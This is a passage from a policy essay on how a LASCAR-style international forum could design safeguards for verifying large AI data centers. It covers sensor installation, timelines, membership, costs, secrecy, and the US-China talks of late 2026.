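| Networking | Few outside connections, space for a gateway, taps between servers | After the network goes live |
| Accelerator installation | Serial numbers, seals, probes on power cables, locked server enclosures | After the servers start their normal work |
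| Replacement | Records of where old accelerators go, another chance to add sensors | After the old accelerators leave the site |

The deadlines in the right-hand column are inferred from what each feature requires, because published proposals rarely give them. Baker and colleagues do suggest visits during construction, but only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Late changes should be easier than at a reprocessing plant, because technicians can enter a data hall, whereas radiation permanently keeps people out of a reprocessing cell. Baker and colleagues also expect that engineers could fit external sensors to accelerators already in use. The main expense would be lost computing time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the computing hardware for a gigawatt of server power at about $30 billion. If that hardware is useful for five years, each idle day costs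 about $16 million, and a week's shutdown to install sensors costs about $115 million. An owner could reduce the loss by closing one hall at a time.

Labor could be a problem too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records 201,600 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators at Abilene in October 2026. If fitting a probe to each one and checking it takes ten minutes, the job would take 4,200 eight-hour person-days, well above the 2,400 person-days of routine inspection that the IAEA's formula would allow at Rokkasho in a year. Fitting one sensor to each rack of 72 accelerators would take only 58 person-days at the same rate. Baker and colleagues mention this option for inspectors who can accept larger errors.

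Taps on the connections between accelerators do not fit into the building sequence, because manufacturers sometimes package the networking hardware with the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to ask the chip's designers for them, probably years before anyone clears a site. The same is true of security features inside the chip. LASCAR had no equivalent problem, because a reprocessing plant's tanks and pipes are built for that plant.

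### Four years against one or two

LASCAR took 43 months from its first meeting to its last plenary. In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the sites it tracked needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, so the slowest needed about as long as the forum took.

The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, in Memphis, and it was probably optimistic. Epoch AI expected the site to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, but in April it still had less than 40 percent of the computing power it would have by November. In November it was the largest known AI data center, and its computers alone could draw 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

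A new forum that first met in January 2027 and worked at LASCAR's pace would report in August 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the five largest planned sites, all of which should be complete by the end of 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028.

Data centers would also change while the forum met. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 70-fold in 43 months. Growth may well slow before then. If the trend continued from Colossus 2's level in late November 2026, the record would reach about 5.3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected only 3.7 million for that date.

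Accelerators change quickly as well. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. By October 2026, Epoch AI was counting B300s at Abilene and expecting a newer generation, Rubin, at other sites. For one site, it lowered its forecast from 325,400 Rubin chips to 196,800 and added 202,000 B300s. A forum that specified a sensor for one chip model could find that the data center had installed a different one.

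Inspectors would have more chances to add safeguards to data centers than they had at Rokkasho, a one-off plant where a missed chance was usually gone for good. Data centers open in stages, and their owners replace the accelerators several times during the life of the building. The racks are also standard products, so a change to one design could reach many sites. It would make sense for a forum to write most of its requirements for racks and network equipment, and only a short list for buildings.

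The forum could issue that short list within a year, because early drawings, separate power meters, camera positions and a limited number of outside connections require little research. For the harder items, Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programs, then having first-rate attackers try to defeat the equipment, and only then manufacturing it in quantity. If each step took a year, the equipment would arrive in 2030, and the forum would meanwhile have to update the specifications for new accelerators.

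### Members and money

A forum on the largest data centers would be of little use unless both the United States and China took part. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Those three countries could still host a few very large sites.

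Other states matter because their companies make advanced chips and the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced logic chips, and three firms in South Korea and the United States supply the fast memory. A forum could hardly plan to track accelerators from the factory without these companies. China would not accept Taiwan as a member state, but TSMC might attend as a company, much as plant operators attended LASCAR.

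States outside the forum would want some reason to trust its work. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States and China made an agreement, other countries might rely on each to watch the other, since both would have good reason to look for violations. That would reassure them about cheating by one side, but not about violations the two agreed to overlook.

LASCAR had a willing funder because Japan needed other governments to accept Rokkasho. The closest counterpart today may be a country that wants American accelerators and must convince Washington that nobody will misuse them. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how buyers use exported chips could let the United States replace some country-wide bans. The United Arab Emirates is a plausible candidate, although nobody has publicly proposed it for this role. Epoch AI projects that a site there, owned by the Emirati company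 G42 and used by OpenAI, will have the computing power of 2 million H100s by January 2028.

American policy could remove this incentive. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said the government would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, and he announced penalties for those that try, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If that becomes firm policy, fewer countries will have a large data center of their own to pay for, as Japan had the Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

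A forum like LASCAR, which was a series of meetings, would cost little by the AI industry's standards, even with its own test equipment. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on the guard processors described earlier, and a further $2–10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. Together, these come to at most about 0.03 percent of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of server power, including the buildings. As of early 2025, most of the research problems that Baker and colleagues list were receiving little or no attention.

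### Seats for the companies

Companies would need seats on an AI forum because they know how the equipment works, but LASCAR shows the risk of giving them too many. The forum could let companies comment on feasibility and cost and leave the final recommendations to governments and inspectors. It could also publish any disagreement, which LASCAR did not do.

Deciding which company counts as the operator is harder for a data center than for a reprocessing plant. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as its users. The owner knows how many accelerators are in the building and how much electricity they draw, but possibly only the users know what they are training. An operator declaration would therefore need information from both the owner and the users. The forum would also have to decide who is responsible for discrepancies between what they report,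 because otherwise each company could blame another.

Chip designers should probably take part too, for the reason given above. Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei could say whether a future rack has room for a tap and what adding one would cost. But each would also learn about the other's products, which neither would want.

### Protecting secrets

LASCAR's members shared information because their papers stayed confidential. Sharing would be harder between rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. One of them, by Ding, studies American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and finds that sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

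A forum could avoid some of this by keeping real models out of its work. It could set up a small test data center, run harmless programs on it, and let American and Chinese teams take turns cheating and inspecting. Neither country would have to show the other its own sites. The test could also use older accelerators. Trump said on 20 November that he wants to sell China only "older chips", so the latest chips would probably be unavailable anyway. Results from old hardware might not carry over to new, but they would show whether a method works at all.

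The forum would also have to decide how much to publish. If it describes an instrument openly, outside experts can look for flaws and both sides have more reason to trust the instrument, but a cheat can also read the description. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some details and keep others secret, so that a violator has to worry about both. LASCAR published only conclusions, which were too general for anyone to test. For AI, outsiders should at least be able to read the results of attempts to defeat the equipment.

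### Advice, a standard or a treaty

Advice like LASCAR's is quick to agree on because it commits nobody, and for the same reason a builder can ignore it.

At the other extreme, a forum could write treaty text. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for AI, because both combine legal duties with inspections. Some draft text already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes language from the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, under which each side monitored the other with satellites and other remote sensors and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. It also adapts features of IAEA safeguards that encourage people to report violations, but notes that those safeguards don't protect informants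 from their own governments.

A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a building, which technical advice cannot. But it would take years to negotiate, and its text would be poorly suited to technical details such as the dimensions of a sensor.

A technical standard lies between the two. It could specify where a meter connects, how much space a gateway needs and what format a declaration takes. Companies could write these requirements into their contracts without waiting for a treaty, and a government could make them a condition of an export license or a planning permit. A standard would not settle who may inspect or what counts as a violation, and it could soon be out of date where equipment changes fast. It still seems the most useful first product, because data centers built to it would be easier to inspect under any later agreement.

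*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with trial audits and inspections of only the largest groups of accelerators, with care to protect trade secrets. Trials would help in developing a standard because inspectors could find mistakes, such as a camera with a blocked view of the racks, before builders repeat them in hundreds of data centers.

### Rivals instead of allies

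LASCAR's five governments were allies, and Japan, whose plant was the main concern, had already agreed to inspections. The United States and China are rivals and have not agreed to comparable inspections of data centers. An AI forum would therefore have to address inspectors' access, the question that made the Hexapartite talks on centrifuges so difficult.

The history of arms control suggests that rivals can come to accept on-site inspections, but that this takes much longer than building a data center. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to such inspections were an obstacle to agreements. The two sides reached their first agreements in the early 1970s by relying on satellites and other remote monitoring. They accepted regular on-site inspections about fifteen years later, in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Baker and colleagues note that a severe shock can speed up progress,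 as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. A forum that had already tested its instruments would be valuable after such a shock.

The gap between the two countries could be as serious an obstacle as mistrust. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They also think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

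China could object to limits on AI in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. An agreement that froze the largest sites at their present size would preserve that gap. A forum on methods does not have to propose limits, so China could join without agreeing to stay behind, though it might still suspect that limits would come next.

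### No inspectorate to advise

LASCAR had no authority, but it advised an agency whose safeguards Japan was legally bound to accept. No AI body has comparable powers over American and Chinese data centers, so there might be no agency to act on a forum's report.

Baker and colleagues compare two kinds of inspectorate. The two governments could inspect each other, which would be quicker to arrange and would draw on their intelligence services. Or they could use a third party, which each government might trust more not to steal secrets or damage equipment. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expresses the hope that an International AI Agency might eventually grow out of the existing AI summits and the network of government AI safety institutes.

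Inspectors could start without waiting for new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often make up for methods that are not ready. Ansari cautions that inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding audits, which include destructive tests of sample hardware, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

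These options show that an inspectorate is possible, but a forum would need an existing one to advise. Until there is one, which could take a few years, a national regulator or a large customer would have to argue for the sampling line or the camera mount while the builder is still drawing up contracts. They could require the equipment but could not give a foreign government much confidence in its readings.

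### Accelerators already sold

Companies will keep building while governments talk. Staged construction only partly solves this problem, because requirements for racks that have yet to be installed do not affect accelerators that have already left the factory.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed agreements and divide the agreements' measures into three tasks: monitoring known sites, tracking new accelerators, and finding hidden ones. They find that the proposals concentrate on known sites, with seven of the eight including on-site inspectors, for instance. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden accelerators to fail first, as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. Satellites can reliably find a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are harder to distinguish from other buildings.

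They also report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. A tenth of that remainder would more than fill three data centers of 100,000 accelerators each.

If every new accelerator were registered, inspectors would have to search only for those sold earlier. Each year without a register adds to the number they would have to find. A forum should therefore probably work on factory records before data centers, even though LASCAR's experience suggests starting with the buildings. LASCAR could concentrate on the plant because Japan already had to account for all its plutonium.

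### Critics and defenders of the nuclear comparison

Many writers doubt that nuclear experience is much use for AI. According to Hatz, their reasons are that AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and governments do not agree on how dangerous it is. The danger of nuclear weapons, by contrast, was clear after Hiroshima. Several authors she reviews therefore think it would be wrong to copy any one existing institution.

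*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a strong objection to any promise that inspectors could certify a model as safe, but a much weaker one to counting accelerators or metering their electricity, which are also physical measurements.

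Mauricio Baker, who led the six-layer study, defended the comparison with nuclear verification in an earlier paper from 2023. According to Hatz, he argued that AI verification might become no harder than the nuclear problems states have already handled, if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods and institutions ahead of time. Hatz thinks a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show which approaches are likely to fail. Rokkasho's inflexible contracts are an example of such an approach.

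### The talks in late 2026

The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its aims, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two countries expected to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. These aims did not include inspecting data centers.

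Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

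Trump went further that day and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. WGCU reported that he gave no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Any limit on training or on the use of large data centers would raise the question of how to verify it, but the announcement does not show that either government is considering one.

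The exchange on testing models comes closest to providing an opening for a technical forum, because it should bring together specialists from both countries. They could add a working group on meters, seals and chip records without settling what the guardrails will be. Its members would have to work around a dispute over the hardware. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. A joint test data center might need an exemption from those rules before Chinese engineers could log in. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss these issues in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
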